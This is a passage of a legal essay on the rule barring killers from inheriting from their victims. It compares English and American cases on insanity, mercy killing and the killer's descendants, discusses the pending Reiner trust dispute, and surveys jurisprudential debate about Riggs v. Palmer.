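*Cleaver v. Mutual Reserve Fund Life Association* (1892) concerned a policy that James Maybrick had taken out on his life for the benefit of his wife Florence, whom a jury convicted of poisoning him. Lord Justice Fry reasoned that courts cannot enforce rights that result directly from the claimant's crime. He added that judges should read the general words of an Act of Parliament as subject to the same principle.

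That addition decided *Re Sigsworth* (1935), in which a son had apparently murdered his mother and then killed himself. Her will left him everything, but *Cleaver* barred him from taking under it. Because the gift failed, she was treated as having died intestate, and the Administration of Estates Act 1925 provided that a widow's estate "shall" go to her children. The son was her only child, but Mr Justice Clauson refused to let his estate have the property. He relied on public policy, which he treated as a limit on the meaning of Parliament's general words.

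This resembles the milder version of Judge Earl's override argument, that legislators write with settled principles in mind. The argument was more convincing in England, because Fry had stated the principle thirty-three years before Parliament passed the 1925 Act.

The English rule was also very broad. In *Re Giles* (1972), a wife killed her husband with a single blow and pleaded guilty to manslaughter on the ground of diminished responsibility, a partial defence for people with an abnormality of mind. The criminal court sent her to a secure hospital for treatment. The judge in the property case held that she could not inherit, and that the rule applied whether or not she deserved punishment or moral blame.

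The Forfeiture Act 1982 now lets a court relax the rule if "the justice of the case" requires it. The judge must consider how the offender and the dead person behaved, and any other circumstances that seem material. In *Re K* (1985), the judge used this power to let a widow inherit in full. Her husband had beaten her for years, and she killed him when a shotgun she was threatening him with went off. She was eligible for relief because her crime was manslaughter, and the Act excludes only people convicted of murder.

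English judges therefore apply a broad rule and then decide, largely by fault, how much of it to enforce. Utah's exception for manifest injustice works in a similar way, but it would not have helped the widow in *Re K*, because it applies only when there is no conviction. A drawback of the English approach is that a family cannot be sure who will inherit until a judge has weighed the conduct of both the killer and the victim.

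### Carelessness and mercy

In American law, whether a killer can inherit mostly depends on whether the killing was intentional. Maryland's judges developed their slayer rule without a statute. As the Court of Appeals of Maryland summarised it in *Cook v. Grierson* (2004), a killer loses the inheritance or insurance money only if the killing was both felonious and intentional. In *Schifanelli v. Wallace* (1974), the same court had decided, on the basis of fault, that a beneficiary whose gross negligence caused the death could still collect on the life insurance policy.

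Taken literally, the no-profit maxim would apply much more widely. Suppose a husband causes a crash by speeding and kills his wife, who has left him her half of their house. He has done wrong and profits from it. But people making wills know that accidents happen, and most wives would probably still want the husband to have their half. Barring him from inheriting would defeat the will without removing any motive for the crash.

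Intention is a less satisfactory test when the motive is mercy. A man who gives his dying wife a fatal injection because she begs him to has killed her intentionally and feloniously, so he loses his inheritance under the usual American wording, while a husband who kills his wife by speeding keeps his. In England the injection is murder, and a murder conviction rules out relief under the Forfeiture Act 1982. If prosecutors accept a plea of manslaughter by diminished responsibility, the judge can let him inherit, so his inheritance may depend on a decision they made for other reasons.

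Assisted suicide raises a different difficulty, because the helper did not do the killing. In *Estate of Schunk* (2008), a Wisconsin appeal court considered a claim that a terminally ill man's wife and daughter had helped him shoot himself. It held that they could inherit even if the claim was true, because someone who helps a person commit suicide has not "killed" them, as the text of the slayer statute requires.

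English courts reach similar results by weighing how much the heir was at fault. In *Dunbar v. Plant* (1998), an engaged couple had agreed to die together and only the woman survived. The Court of Appeal held that the forfeiture rule applied to her because helping a suicide is a crime, but a majority used the 1982 Act to give her full relief from it. In *Ninian v. Findlay* (2019), a judge also gave full relief to a widow who had helped her incurably ill husband travel to a Swiss clinic to end his life.

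The two methods would differ on an heir who talks a depressed relative into suicide to get the money. On the Wisconsin reading, that heir has not killed anyone either, so the relatives would need another ground to keep the property from him. An English judge could refuse relief. A broad rule with discretion seems better here than a narrow definition, because the same act can be kind or predatory.

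### Insanity

In *Estate of Ladd* (1979), a California Court of Appeal case, Gloria Ladd had killed her two teenage sons. She was contemplating suicide and did not want to leave them as homeless orphans. A judge found that she had committed first-degree murder but had been insane at the time, and sent her to a state hospital. The boys had died without wills, so she was their heir. Their uncle objected, citing a statute that barred inheritance by anyone who had "unlawfully and intentionally" caused the death.

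The court let her inherit, for these reasons:

1. The statute made a murder conviction or acquittal conclusive in the inheritance case.
2. A finding of guilt becomes a conviction only when the court pronounces judgment on it, and the judgment here sent her for treatment.
3. California courts commonly call such a judgment an acquittal.
4. The legislature had apparently sorted killers by culpability, and the insanity defence identifies people whom the law does not hold responsible.
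5. An insane person cannot commit a crime, and so cannot kill "unlawfully" or "intentionally".

The decision relies on both the statutory text and the idea of fault. Its weakest step is the claim that an insane person cannot act intentionally. Ladd meant to kill her sons and had a reason, however disordered. Someone can intend a death without being able to understand that it is wrong, so the word "unlawfully" supports the court's conclusion better than "intentionally" does.

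The court also argued, persuasively, that it would be strange to bar an insane killer while letting a less ill one inherit. At the time, a Californian with a similar mental condition could plead diminished capacity, be acquitted of murder and voluntary manslaughter, and inherit. In England, a judge let an insane killer inherit in *Re Houghton* (1915), whereas the widow in *Re Giles*, who was ill but not legally insane, could not.

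Other American courts disagree about whether the rule covers insane killers. Maryland let one take under her victim's will in *Ford v. Ford* (1986). But in *Estate of Kissinger* (2009), the Supreme Court of Washington barred a man who had killed his mother and stepbrother, although a criminal court had found him not guilty by reason of insanity. *The Rob Reiner Family Tragedy And the 'Slayer Rule' of Law* (Nass, Staggs and Malmazada, 2026) quotes the court's reasoning that such a finding "does not make an otherwise unlawful act lawful". The court treated insanity as an excuse for the killer only, and relied on the trial judge's finding that he had intended to kill.

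### The Reiner estate

California's courts may soon face the question again. On December 14, 2025, the film director Rob Reiner and his wife Michele, a photographer, were found stabbed to death in their Los Angeles home. Prosecutors have charged their son Nick with both murders, and he has pleaded not guilty. Nass and colleagues thought it likely that his lawyers would raise insanity. Using press estimates of his parents' wealth, they calculated that he could inherit over $50 million if the defence succeeded and the slayer statute did not apply. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that his first lawyer said Nick Reiner was not guilty of murder "pursuant to the laws of California", which would fit either an insanity defence or a plain denial.

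Nass and colleagues write that California courts have not directly addressed insanity. *Ladd* did address it, but under an earlier statute. The current statute bars a person who "feloniously and intentionally kills", and if there is no final conviction, it lets a court decide on the balance of probabilities whether that happened. An acquittal no longer settles the matter, so the first three steps of *Ladd*'s reasoning have lost most of their force. The argument that an insane person commits no crime still applies, perhaps more strongly, because killing "feloniously" seems to require committing a felony. A court that preferred *Kissinger* would have to explain what "feloniously" adds to the statute.

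No court can decide that question until someone establishes who killed the Reiners. A grand jury indicted Nick Reiner in July 2026, and the district attorney announced on September 15 that he would not seek the death penalty, according to MyNewsLA's *January Grand Jury Hearing Set for Reiner Murder Case* (2026). The judge has scheduled a January 13, 2027, hearing on whether to keep the grand jury transcripts sealed.

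The current property dispute is over a separate trust of about $1.5 million, which Reiner wants to use to hire a private defence lawyer. FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Nick Reiner granted $300 monthly allowance as trust fund dispute continues* reports that his parents set it up in 1993, with half payable at thirty and the rest at thirty-five. The trustee has asked the court to decide whether and when the slayer statute applies, and to freeze the fund until then. Reiner's lawyer replied that the statute "requires a determination, not a mere accusation", according to Global News' *Nick Reiner blocked from accessing trust fund ahead of murder trial*. The parties are due to attend mediation on December 16, 2026. If they settle, the trustee must ask the court by February 16 to approve the terms, and MyNewsLA's *Judge Clarifies Nick Reiner's Participation Mode in Upcoming Mediation* (2026) lists March 17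 for any hearing.

ABC Audio's *Nick Reiner case in probate court* (2026) reports the trustee's practical argument that nobody could recover the money after a conviction. This happened in California after a youth named Weber murdered his family for their property in 1904. The inheritance went to the lawyers who unsuccessfully defended him. According to a 1913 law note quoted in *Ladd*, public anger at this led to the state's first slayer statute in 1905.

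But Reiner's money, unlike Weber's, may not have come from the killings. He turned thirty in September 2023, more than two years before his parents died. If half the fund was already due to him then, he did not gain it by their deaths, and the no-profit maxim gives no reason to take it from him even if a jury convicts him. His lawyers also argue that much of the money came from his grandfather, the entertainer Carl Reiner (The News International, *Nick Reiner's attorneys push back on Slayer Statute claim*, 2026). The trustee denies that anyone wrongly withheld the 2023 payment, and says that after a conviction the law would treat Reiner as having died before his parents, so his brother and sister would take the trust. That may be right for money not yet due, but money already owed to him in 2023 looks more like his own property, which slayer rules are not supposed to take.

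### The killer's children

Treating the killer as already dead can also help his children. In *Re DWS* (2000), a man had murdered both his parents, who left no wills. The English statute let a grandchild inherit only if the grandchild's own parent had died first. The killer was alive, so the Court of Appeal held that his young son could not inherit. Parliament reversed this rule in 2011, on the advice of the Law Commission, the official body that reviews English law. Since February 2012, the law has treated a killer who loses an inheritance as having died immediately before the victim.

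*Cook v. Grierson* raised the same problem in Maryland. Charles Grierson stabbed his father Frederick to death in January 2002, pleaded guilty to second-degree murder and was sentenced to thirty years in prison. Frederick left no will. Charles's three children claimed a share of the estate, but the intestacy statute defined "issue" to exclude the descendants of a living descendant. The Court of Appeals of Maryland held that they could not inherit while their father was alive.

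The children asked the judges to treat Charles as having died first, or to impose a constructive trust. The court rejected the trust because it thought Charles had never acquired anything that he could hold for them. It refused to treat him as having died first because only the legislature could change the rules of intestacy. It noted that forty-two states had slayer statutes by then, and that twenty-seven of those treated the killer as having died before the victim, but Maryland had no such statute to interpret.

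The court denied that it was punishing the children. If Frederick had died naturally, Charles would have inherited and they would have received nothing, so treating Charles as having died first would have left them better off than Frederick's natural death. That is true of the day Frederick died, but it leaves out the chance that they would eventually have inherited some of the money from Charles, which the slayer rule had removed.

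It also seems odd for judges to follow the statute so strictly here when they had already departed from it to exclude Charles. But the maxim excludes the killer without settling who takes the property instead, and since the state statutes disagreed about that, a court could fairly leave it to legislators.

The results in Maryland were still hard to justify by any purpose. In *Diep v. Rivas* (2000), a man killed his wife and himself, and $150,000 of insurance on her life was payable to the nearest surviving class of relatives. Under the policy's wording these were his relatives, not hers, so the court let his brother and sister collect ahead of her father. A killer's siblings could therefore profit from his victim's death, while a victim's own grandchildren could not inherit. Both outcomes followed from the text. In Tennessee, where the statute defined issue as all direct descendants, a killer's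 child had been able to inherit from the victim.

### Inheriting through someone else

One reason against letting the killer's child inherit is that the child may die young and leave the killer as heir. A similar case arose in New York, involving the killer's wife rather than his child. Brandon Palladino killed his mother-in-law, Dianne Edwards, and pleaded guilty to manslaughter. Edwards's only child, Palladino's wife Deanna, inherited everything. Less than a year later, Deanna died of an accidental drug overdose without a will, leaving Palladino as her sole heir.

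In *Matter of Edwards*, a New York appeal court ruled against the killer, although he had a good literal argument that he was inheriting from his wife, whom he had not killed, and that the property had become hers outright. Farrell Fritz's *Appellate Division Upholds Equitable Extension of Slayer Rule* (2014) recounts that the court relied on equity and on causation, finding "a clear causal link between the wrongdoing and the benefits sought". The court followed a 1994 Illinois decision that stopped two men from inheriting their murdered grandmother's estate through their mother, who died a few months after the killing.

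Palladino's side warned that the extension would be unworkable if, for example, the second death came ten years after the first. The court declined to decide hypothetical cases and said it would consider each case on its facts, which is reasonable for a judge but gives families little guidance.

A more definite test is whether the property would have reached the killer if he had not killed. If Edwards had lived, her daughter Deanna would probably have died before her, and Palladino would have received nothing from her estate. But if Deanna had lived for another thirty years, her mother would have died anyway in that time. The killing would then only have brought the inheritance forward, and the case for taking all of it from him would be weaker. A long interval also gives the intermediate heir time to make a will. If Deanna had known what her husband did and still chosen to leave him the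 money, a court would have had to override her wishes as well as the intestacy statute to keep it from him.

### Why the reasons for the rule divide

Lawyers have defended slayer rules as ways to carry out the victim's probable wishes, deter killing, and prevent unjust enrichment (keeping a gain that the law regards as wrongly acquired). All three reasons support barring Elmer Palmer from inheriting, but they lead to different results when the killer acted out of mercy or was insane.

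| Reason for the rule | Killing a dying person who asked for it | Killing by an insane person |
|---|---|---|
| Victim's probable wishes | Killer inherits | Depends on the family |
| Deterrence | Killer probably does not inherit | Killer inherits |
| Unjust enrichment | Killer does not inherit, though the gain may be small | Depends on whether the act must be blameworthy |

A woman who begs her husband to end her pain presumably doesn't want him to lose their home for doing it. If her wishes were all that mattered, she should even be able to write a will that lets him inherit anyway. Deterrence is a reason not to make an exception. The threat of disinheritance will not stop many people who act from love, but exempting them would tempt others to hasten a sick relative's death and call it mercy, since the dead person cannot contradict them.

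Unjust enrichment also counts against the husband, because he acquired the property by a crime. But his gain is hard to measure. If his wife had two weeks to live and was not thinking of changing her will, the killing did little more for him than deliver the property two weeks early. Taking the whole estate from him removes far more than he gained, which suggests that courts also want to punish or deter.

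Deterrence is almost irrelevant to an insane killer who cannot understand that the act is wrong. The victim's wishes are harder to guess. Some parents would want a seriously ill child to have money for treatment whatever the child had done, and others would want everything to go to their remaining children. A judge who had to choose would mostly be imagining what the victim would have said, much as Earl imagined putting the question in Riggs to the lawmaker.

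The disagreement between *Ladd* and *Kissinger* over insane killers also arises in unjust enrichment. People often have to return money without having done anything blameworthy, for instance when a bank pays it into the wrong account. By the same reasoning, Gloria Ladd should not have kept her sons' property. But the bank never meant to pay the recipient, whereas the intestacy statute did pass the boys' property to their mother, and the usual reason for undoing that is that the heir committed a wrong. If she was not responsible for the killing, the maxim does not clearly apply to her, and a court would need some other principle to bar her from inheriting.

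## What judges and philosophers have made of Riggs since 1921

*Riggs* is better known among legal philosophers than its role in inheritance law would suggest. Most states now have slayer statutes, so their courts rarely need it. But the case is a convenient test for theories about how judges should read statutes and about what law is, because almost everyone approves of the result and lawyers have never agreed on what justified it.

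### Cardozo and a Harvard textbook

Benjamin Cardozo began to restore the decision's reputation in *The Nature of the Judicial Process* (1921), lectures he gave while serving on the court that had decided it. He thought that a judge in a difficult case often finds several sound principles that lead to different results. The principles that courts must give effect to a valid will and that civil courts may not add to the punishment for a crime both favoured Elmer Palmer. The no-profit maxim went against him, and Cardozo considered it more general and more deeply rooted in people's sense of justice. He thought the judges followed it because they were convinced that it led to justice, and because society gained more by denying a criminal his profit than by enforcing a legal right of ownership.

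Cardozo defended the decision more candidly than Judge Earl had, because he said openly that the judges had made a choice. Earl wrote as if the lawmakers or the common law had already settled the matter. Judge Shauck and Commissioner Ryan had made much the same point as Cardozo, but as a criticism. Cardozo, however, treated the duty to enforce wills as one principle among others, which a judge may find outweighed. He did not really answer Judge Gray's objection that the legislature had already made the choice.

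The case then entered law teaching through *The Legal Process*, a textbook by the Harvard professor Henry M. Hart Jr. and his colleague Albert Sacks, last revised in 1958. *The Great Murdering-Heir Case* recounts that the book presented *Riggs* as an exemplary decision and gave its name to the approach that dominated the American legal profession after the Second World War. Hart and Sacks favoured purposive reading, or interpreting a rule by what it was made to achieve. They held that a judge should assume legislators were reasonable people pursuing reasonable purposes in a reasonable way, unless the contrary was unmistakable.

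Their method resembles Earl's imagined conversation with the lawmakers but is easier to defend, because a judge who attributes a purpose to a statute makes no claim about what any legislator was thinking. But the New York statute of wills had at least two purposes. It let owners decide who should have their property, and Elmer had poisoned his grandfather to stop him from doing that. It also made inheritance predictable by requiring strict formalities, which was Gray's point. A judge who knows both purposes still has to decide which matters more.

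### Principles that have weight

In "The Model of Rules" (1967), the American philosopher Ronald Dworkin used *Riggs* to attack legal positivism, the theory that what counts as law in a society depends ultimately on social facts, such as what its legislature has enacted and what its judges accept as binding. A positivist can think a law is wicked and still accept that it is law. The Oxford philosopher H. L. A. Hart (a different Hart from the Harvard professor) developed the best-known modern version. He held that every legal system has a rule of recognition, a practice among officials that fixes the tests a rule must pass to count as law. American judges, for example, regularly refuse to apply statutes that conflict with the Constitution and believe they are obliged to do so.

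Dworkin's argument runs as follows:

1. Rules apply all or nothing. If a rule requires three witnesses, a will with only two is invalid. If two rules conflict, one of them cannot be valid as it stands.
2. Principles have weight. A principle gives a judge a reason to decide one way, but other principles may outweigh it, and it is still a principle when they do.
3. Judges in hard cases treat some principles as binding on them. The New York judges did not regard the no-profit maxim as something they were free to ignore.
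4. Such principles belong to the law because lawyers and the public have come to think them appropriate, and no fixed test could identify them all or measure their weight.
5. The law therefore contains standards that the positivist's test leaves out.

Shapiro's *The "Hart-Dworkin" Debate* (2007) explains the argument with another of Dworkin's examples, in which a New Jersey court held a car manufacturer liable for an injury even though the injured person had signed a waiver. Dworkin thought that if people stopped finding it unfair to profit from a wrong, the no-profit maxim would lose most of its influence even if no court overruled it.

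Dworkin also conceded that people often profit legally from their wrongs. Under the doctrine of adverse possession, someone who trespasses on land for long enough can acquire a right to it. An employee who breaks a contract to take a better-paid job may owe the old employer damages, but keeps the new salary. A man who jumps bail and makes a brilliant investment in another state may go back to jail, but he keeps the profit. In Dworkin's view, these examples show only that a principle can bear on a case and still be outweighed, not that a complete statement of the maxim would have to list them as exceptions.

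This explains how the maxim can be part of the law even though the law often lets wrongdoers profit. But if the maxim only has weight, Earl's override argument is incomplete, because he needed to explain why the maxim outweighed the statute of wills. Adverse possession suggests an explanation. Statutes that limit the time for suing trespassers deal with people who may have no right to the land, so the legislators must have expected some wrongdoers to gain. New York's legislators presumably had no such expectation about murderers, and Elmer's inheritance, unlike the trespasser's gain, was a windfall.

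Some positivists replied to Dworkin that judges had made such principles law by using them for a long time. As Shapiro notes, this reply works badly for the New Jersey case, where the court relied on a principle that seemed entirely new. It works better for *Riggs*, because the no-profit maxim was old and familiar. But no earlier New York court had used the maxim to keep an heir from property that a statute gave him. Long use therefore shows that the maxim was law, but not how much weight it had against a statute.

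Joseph Raz, another positivist, denied that a standard becomes part of a country's law whenever its judges have to apply it. A court may have to apply French law to a French contract, but that does not make French law part of its own country's law. In the same way, judges may have a legal duty to apply moral principles that are not law. On this view the judges could still take the farm from Elmer, but they would have been making new law when they did.

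Jules Coleman argued that officials can agree on a test of law that mentions morality and then disagree about what morality requires. H. L. A. Hart accepted this reply in a postscript published after his death. But it fits *Riggs* poorly, because Gray wrote that the question was outside "the domain of conscience" rather than offering a rival view of what morality required. Dworkin also objected more generally, as Kyritsis (2022) summarises in *"Semantic Sting" Controversy*, that almost any disagreement about standards looks like agreement if described abstractly enough, so a positivist who relies on this reply no longer claims very much.

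### A disagreement about what makes something law

Shapiro thinks that positivists successfully answered Dworkin's 1967 argument, but that these answers do not work against the one in *Law's Empire* (1986). There Dworkin called the decision "Elmer's case" and concentrated on what the judges disagreed about:

1. A statement about what the law requires is true because of certain facts, such as the passing of a statute. Dworkin called these facts the grounds of law.
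2. Lawyers sometimes disagree about whether such a fact occurred, for instance whether enough legislators voted for a bill. This is an empirical disagreement.
3. They can also agree about all the facts and disagree about which of them determine the law. This is a theoretical disagreement.
4. Earl and Gray agreed about the murder, the will and the words of the statute. Earl thought the law also depended on what the legislators would have wanted, and Gray thought it depended on the plain meaning of the words.
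5. According to positivists like Hart, agreement among officials fixes the grounds of law. Where officials do not agree, neither side can be right.
6. Earl and Gray both wrote as if there were a right answer, and positivism cannot explain how there could be one.

Dworkin himself argued that judges interpret legal practice as a whole, looking for the account of it that fits past decisions and also justifies them morally. On this view, Earl and Gray could really disagree about the law, because they could disagree about which account did this best. A judge who thinks statutes deserve obedience because they carry out the aims of elected lawmakers has a reason to side with Earl, while one who values statutes mainly because they let people know their rights and duties in advance will lean towards Gray.

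Silver replied in *Elmer's case* (1987) that positivism can accommodate such disagreements. Judges in the Anglo-American systems have a practice of deciding cases by legal argument, and this practice can give them a legal duty to do so even when they disagree about the grounds of law. This explains why Earl and Gray filled their opinions with authorities instead of stating their preferences. It does not explain how one of them could have been right, since judges can have a duty to argue about a question that has no answer.

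Other positivists deny that there was an answer. They say that judges in this position are arguing about what the law should become, and that they disguise this because the public expects them to apply law rather than make it. Dworkin objected that the public would have noticed by now. He also asked why a judge who was free to improve the law would choose the worse result. In a footnote, Shapiro gives Gray as an example, since Gray voted for an outcome that few people would choose as legislators. But Gray may have wanted to improve something other than inheritance law. Shapiro suggests that a judge in a different case may have been trying to discourage other judges from departing from statutory texts, and that explanation fits Gray equally well.

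Shapiro finds better evidence for Dworkin in the law reviews, where scholars argue about how to read statutes although they have little reason to conceal anything. He still offers a positivist solution, suggesting that the right method of interpretation depends on what the designers of a legal system were trying to achieve and how far they trusted judges. If they trusted judges little, the best method would be one that is hard to abuse, such as following plain meaning. These are matters of historical fact, and people can sincerely disagree about them. On this account, Earl and Gray were disagreeing about how much freedom New York's judges had. But Shapiro admits that parts of a legal system may have grown out of custom, without a designer. The common-law maxims are a good example, so his solution may not cover Earl's override argument.

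### Leiter's evidence from the judges' other opinions

Leiter's *Explaining Theoretical Disagreement* (2009) gives the fullest positivist reply to Dworkin. Leiter points out that Dworkin used only Earl's override argument in 1967 and only the interpretive argument in 1986, which seems inconsistent with taking the judge at his word. He also argues that disagreements like the one in Elmer's case are rare. For every dispute that reaches a highest court, roughly a million never leave a lawyer's office, mostly because lawyers agree about what the law is. Positivism explains this agreement well, so its difficulties with a few unusual cases should count for little.

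Leiter offers two explanations for those cases. The judges may know, perhaps only half-consciously, that there is no settled law and argue as if there were, or they may mistakenly believe there is a right answer. He then looks at how Earl and Gray decided other cases, to see whether either had a settled method of reading statutes.

The court decided *Bockes v. Wemple*, a dispute about compensation for retired judges, on the same day as *Riggs*. Gray wrote there that the legislature's intention is the great principle of interpretation, and that words should have their ordinary meaning unless this would produce a mischief, "some absurd result" or obscurity. Leiter concludes that Gray had forgotten the literalism of his *Riggs* dissent. But the two opinions are consistent if Gray did not think Elmer's inheritance was absurd. He evidently disliked it, though, and should have explained why it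 was not a mischief either.

Leiter traces Gray's vote to his views on property. In *People v. Budd*, Gray thought it unconstitutional for the state to regulate what private grain elevators charged, and he wrote of an owner's "absolute liberty" to make contracts about his property. Leiter infers that Gray wanted to protect a testator's freedom to leave property as he liked. The inference is plausible, but protecting that freedom doesn't clearly favour Elmer, who had ended his grandfather's freedom to change the will by killing him.

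The evidence about Earl concerns *Avery v. Everett* (1888), in which the Court of Appeals held that a convict kept his property even though he was civilly dead. Earl dissented. Leiter thinks that if Earl's view had prevailed, he would not have needed the arguments in *Riggs* to stop Elmer from inheriting. That is doubtful, because Judge Landon had already explained why civil death would not have helped the daughters.

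Leiter also cites a divorce case, *Moller v. Moller*, in which Earl overturned a trial court's decision and found a husband guilty of adultery on the evidence of a prostitute and private detectives. Leiter takes this to show that Earl was revolted by immorality and would have been just as eager to punish Elmer. One divorce case is weak evidence for this. Leiter admits that Earl is harder to explain than Gray, and he notes another opinion in which Earl did ask what purpose the legislature might have had. Leiter also writes as if Elmer was still in jail in 1889, but the authorities had discharged him two years earlier, a fact central to Meyer's thesis. Knowing this would have given Leiter a better reason to suspect that Earl was angry.

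Leiter is more convincing when he says that Earl and Gray hardly discussed each other's way of reading statutes. But he goes too far in adding that neither argued for his own. Earl cited Bacon's *Abridgment*, Blackstone and the Bologna statute to support his.

Smith (2015), in *Agreement and Disagreement in Law*, answers that agreement about results can hide disagreement about method. Suppose one judge follows the plain meaning of statutes and another follows the legislators' intentions. Legislators usually choose words that express their intentions, so the judges might reach the same result in 9,990 of 10,000 disputes. An observer would see only ten disagreements, although the judges used different tests every time. The rarity of cases like *Riggs* therefore doesn't show that lawyers agree about what makes something law.

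In Smith's view, judges who change methods from case to case are still trying to make the whole law consistent, as Dworkin's ideal judge, Hercules, can with his unlimited time and intelligence. They often fail, especially when they feel strongly about the result. If they were merely opportunists, Smith argues, the lawyers on the losing side would have every reason to expose them.

It is hard to tell from the judges' opinions which of these explanations is right, because a judge who picks methods to suit his results may leave much the same record as one who sincerely seeks consistency and doesn't find it. If a judge ever accepted a result he plainly disliked because his method required it, that might suggest he was sincere. Gray arguably did so in *Riggs*, which is some evidence that he took his method seriously.

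### Absurd results

Textualists, who interpret a statute by what its words would have conveyed to a reasonable reader in context, cannot accept Earl's interpretive argument as it stands. They think judges must enforce a rule even when it covers more than its makers would have wanted, as rules often do. Many still want to reach Earl's result, or at least prefer not to defend Gray's.

The long-standing absurdity doctrine seems to help. It lets a judge depart from the clear words of a statute if following them would produce a result that no reasonable legislature could have wanted. The U.S. Supreme Court applied it in *Holy Trinity Church v. United States* (1892), where it let a New York church hire an English clergyman despite a statute against bringing in foreigners under contract to perform "labor or service of any kind". Like Earl in *Riggs* three years before, the Court cited the Bologna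 statute against drawing blood.

The absurdity doctrine is harder to satisfy than Earl's test. Earl asked what the lawmakers would probably have said, whereas a judge who calls a result absurd must believe that no reasonable lawmaker could have intended it. Elmer's inheritance was repugnant, but a rule allowing it may not have been irrational. For thirty years most American courts that faced the question let killers inherit, and they gave intelligible reasons, such as keeping property titles certain. Leiter adds that the legislators could sensibly have meant to enforce every valid will as written, even the wills of people who unwisely trusted a future murderer.

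Judges who accept the doctrine also disagree about what evidence of legislative intent it requires. In *Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill* (1978), the Supreme Court stopped work on a nearly finished dam that had cost about $100 million because it threatened a three-inch fish protected by the Endangered Species Act. According to Shapiro, Chief Justice Burger would follow clear words to an absurd result unless there was strong evidence that Congress had not intended that result, while Justice Powell would do so only if there was strong evidence that Congress had intended it. In *Riggs* there was no evidence of whether the legislature had intended murderers to inherit, so Burger's approach favours Elmer and Powell's favours his aunts.

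The Harvard law professor John Manning rejected the doctrine in *The Absurdity Doctrine* (2003). He argued that legislation depends on compromise, and that its wording may go only as far as enough legislators would accept. A judge who adjusts clear words to avoid a strange result may unknowingly undo that compromise. Textualists already refuse to follow intentions that legislators did not enact, and Manning thought they had no good reason to make an exception for absurd cases. He thought some of those cases would disappear if judges properly considered context and settled legal conventions.

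His objection does not show that Elmer should have inherited. It is hard to imagine New York legislators insisting that murderers be allowed to inherit, and nearly every legislature that has since considered the question has barred them. The objection has more force against judges who decide the details. Legislators have disagreed about whether to require a conviction and whether to let the killer's children inherit, which are the kinds of points they bargain over.

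### The maxim as unwritten law

William Baude and Stephen Sachs developed another argument for textualists in *The Law of Interpretation* (2017). They argue that a new statute is added to existing statutes and unwritten rules, and that judges presume it leaves them in force unless it clearly repeals them. An unwritten rule can therefore affect how a statute applies without outranking it. They write that such rules "can stand on their own authority as a form of common law," in a passage that Baude repeats in *Beyond Textualism?* (2023).

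One of Baude's examples is a federal statute that lets people sue officials for violating their rights. An unwritten immunity bars them from using it to win damages from a judge merely for deciding a case wrongly. Baude argues that a court applying this immunity is still following law it did not make.

Baude does not mention *Riggs* in the lecture, but his reasoning supports the milder version of Earl's override argument, which Judge Graves had developed in Missouri in 1908. If the no-profit maxim was already part of New York's common law, the statute of wills left it in force by not mentioning it. Graves had relied on a Missouri statute that adopted the common law, but Baude's presumption doesn't require one. The presumption also doesn't depend on what the legislators were thinking, so it applies even though they probably never thought about murderers.

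History gives the argument some support. Basile (2026), in *Old Textualism, New Juristocracy*, finds that writers first developed text-centred theories of interpretation between the 1830s and the 1850s. These writers presented themselves as modernisers and were moving away from the view that written laws partly declared unwritten principles. New York's provisions on wills came from its Revised Statutes of about 1830, so their drafters could well have expected judges to read them alongside the maxims. This is uncertain because historians disagree about earlier practice. According to Basile, Manning thinks that most early American authorities denied judges any power to adjust a statute to fit its purpose, while William Eskridge and Farah Peterson think that judges did this regularly.

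The weak point in this argument is the no-profit maxim. It is very broad, whereas judicial immunity is a fairly definite rule, and Dworkin's examples show that the law has never enforced the maxim consistently. A court would need to show that the common law already contained a narrower rule, such as one that nobody may acquire property by killing its owner. The evidence for such a rule before 1889 is poor, which was also the weakness of Graves's opinion. *Armstrong* comes closest, but it concerned insurance and was decided long after the statute was enacted.

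Justice Antonin Scalia, the most influential modern textualist, doubted that judges could simply decree that statutes mean more or less than they say. He accepted that the old rule of reading unclear criminal statutes in the defendant's favour might be valid by "sheer antiquity". The maxim is also old enough to pass that test, but its application to murdering heirs is not, at least in the common law.

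### What each route requires of a judge

A judge could try any of the routes in the table against Elmer Palmer. The differences between the routes are easier to see in a less extreme case, where a son intentionally kills his father in a drunken quarrel with no thought of the estate.

| Route | What the judge must establish | Result for the son |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined lawmakers or purposive reading | What the lawmakers would have decided, or what the statute is for | Uncertain, since reasonable lawmakers might disagree |
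| Absurdity doctrine | That no reasonable legislature could have wanted him to inherit | He probably inherits |
| Weighing principles | That the no-profit maxim outweighs the reasons for following the text | Depends on the weight the judge gives each principle |
| Unwritten background law | That a rule against such gains already existed and the statute did not repeal it | Depends on how earlier courts had defined the rule |
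| Constructive trust | That he acquired the property by a serious wrong, and who should have it instead | He loses the property if the killing was murder |
| Slayer statute with a residual clause | That the case falls under the detailed rules, or under the general principle enacted for omitted cases | He does not inherit if the killing was felonious |

The routes near the top of the table require more guesswork or moral judgment, and their results depend more on the judge. Their main advantage is that a judge can use them even when nobody has prepared for the case. The routes near the bottom are more predictable because earlier courts or legislators have already made many of the decisions, including that the son's motive does not matter. A judge therefore need not imagine what anyone would have said about it.

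The judge may also have to persuade people who think the text should prevail. Imagining how the lawmakers would have answered will not persuade those who think only enacted words count, and weighing principles will not persuade those who think the legislature has already done so. Unwritten background law is more promising, because the judge can point to a rule that existed before the dispute. A residual clause is better still, because the legislature has put the general principle into the text.

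In 1889 New York's judges had no slayer statute to apply and little evidence of a definite background rule. But constructive trusts were available, so Judge Earl could have left the statute of wills as it was and ordered Elmer to hold the farm for his aunts.

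## The no-profit maxim outside inheritance since 1935

Judge Earl could apply the maxim to Elmer Palmer because Palmer had committed murder before he claimed the farm. Most people who benefit from a gap in a rule's wording, such as tax planners, have committed no crime. American courts have sometimes refused tax planners a benefit that the words of a statute gave them, but without using the maxim. Other courts have used the maxim in criminal trials and in disputes over illegal contracts, where they had to decide how closely the wrong and the benefit must be connected.

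### A company that lasted six days

Evelyn Gregory owned all the shares of the United Mortgage Corporation, which held 1,000 shares in another company, Monitor. She wanted to sell the Monitor shares and keep the money. If United Mortgage had simply handed them to her, she would have owed tax on their full value as a dividend. In September 1928 she took a longer route:

1. On September 18 she set up a new company in Delaware, called Averill.
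2. Within three days United Mortgage transferred the Monitor shares to Averill, and Averill issued all its own shares to her. She treated this as a tax-free "reorganization".
3. On September 24 she dissolved Averill and received the Monitor shares as its only shareholder. This counted as a gain on her Averill shares, so she could deduct $57,325.45 of what she had originally paid for her stake in United Mortgage.
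4. She sold the Monitor shares at once for $133,333.33 and reported a capital gain of $76,007.88.

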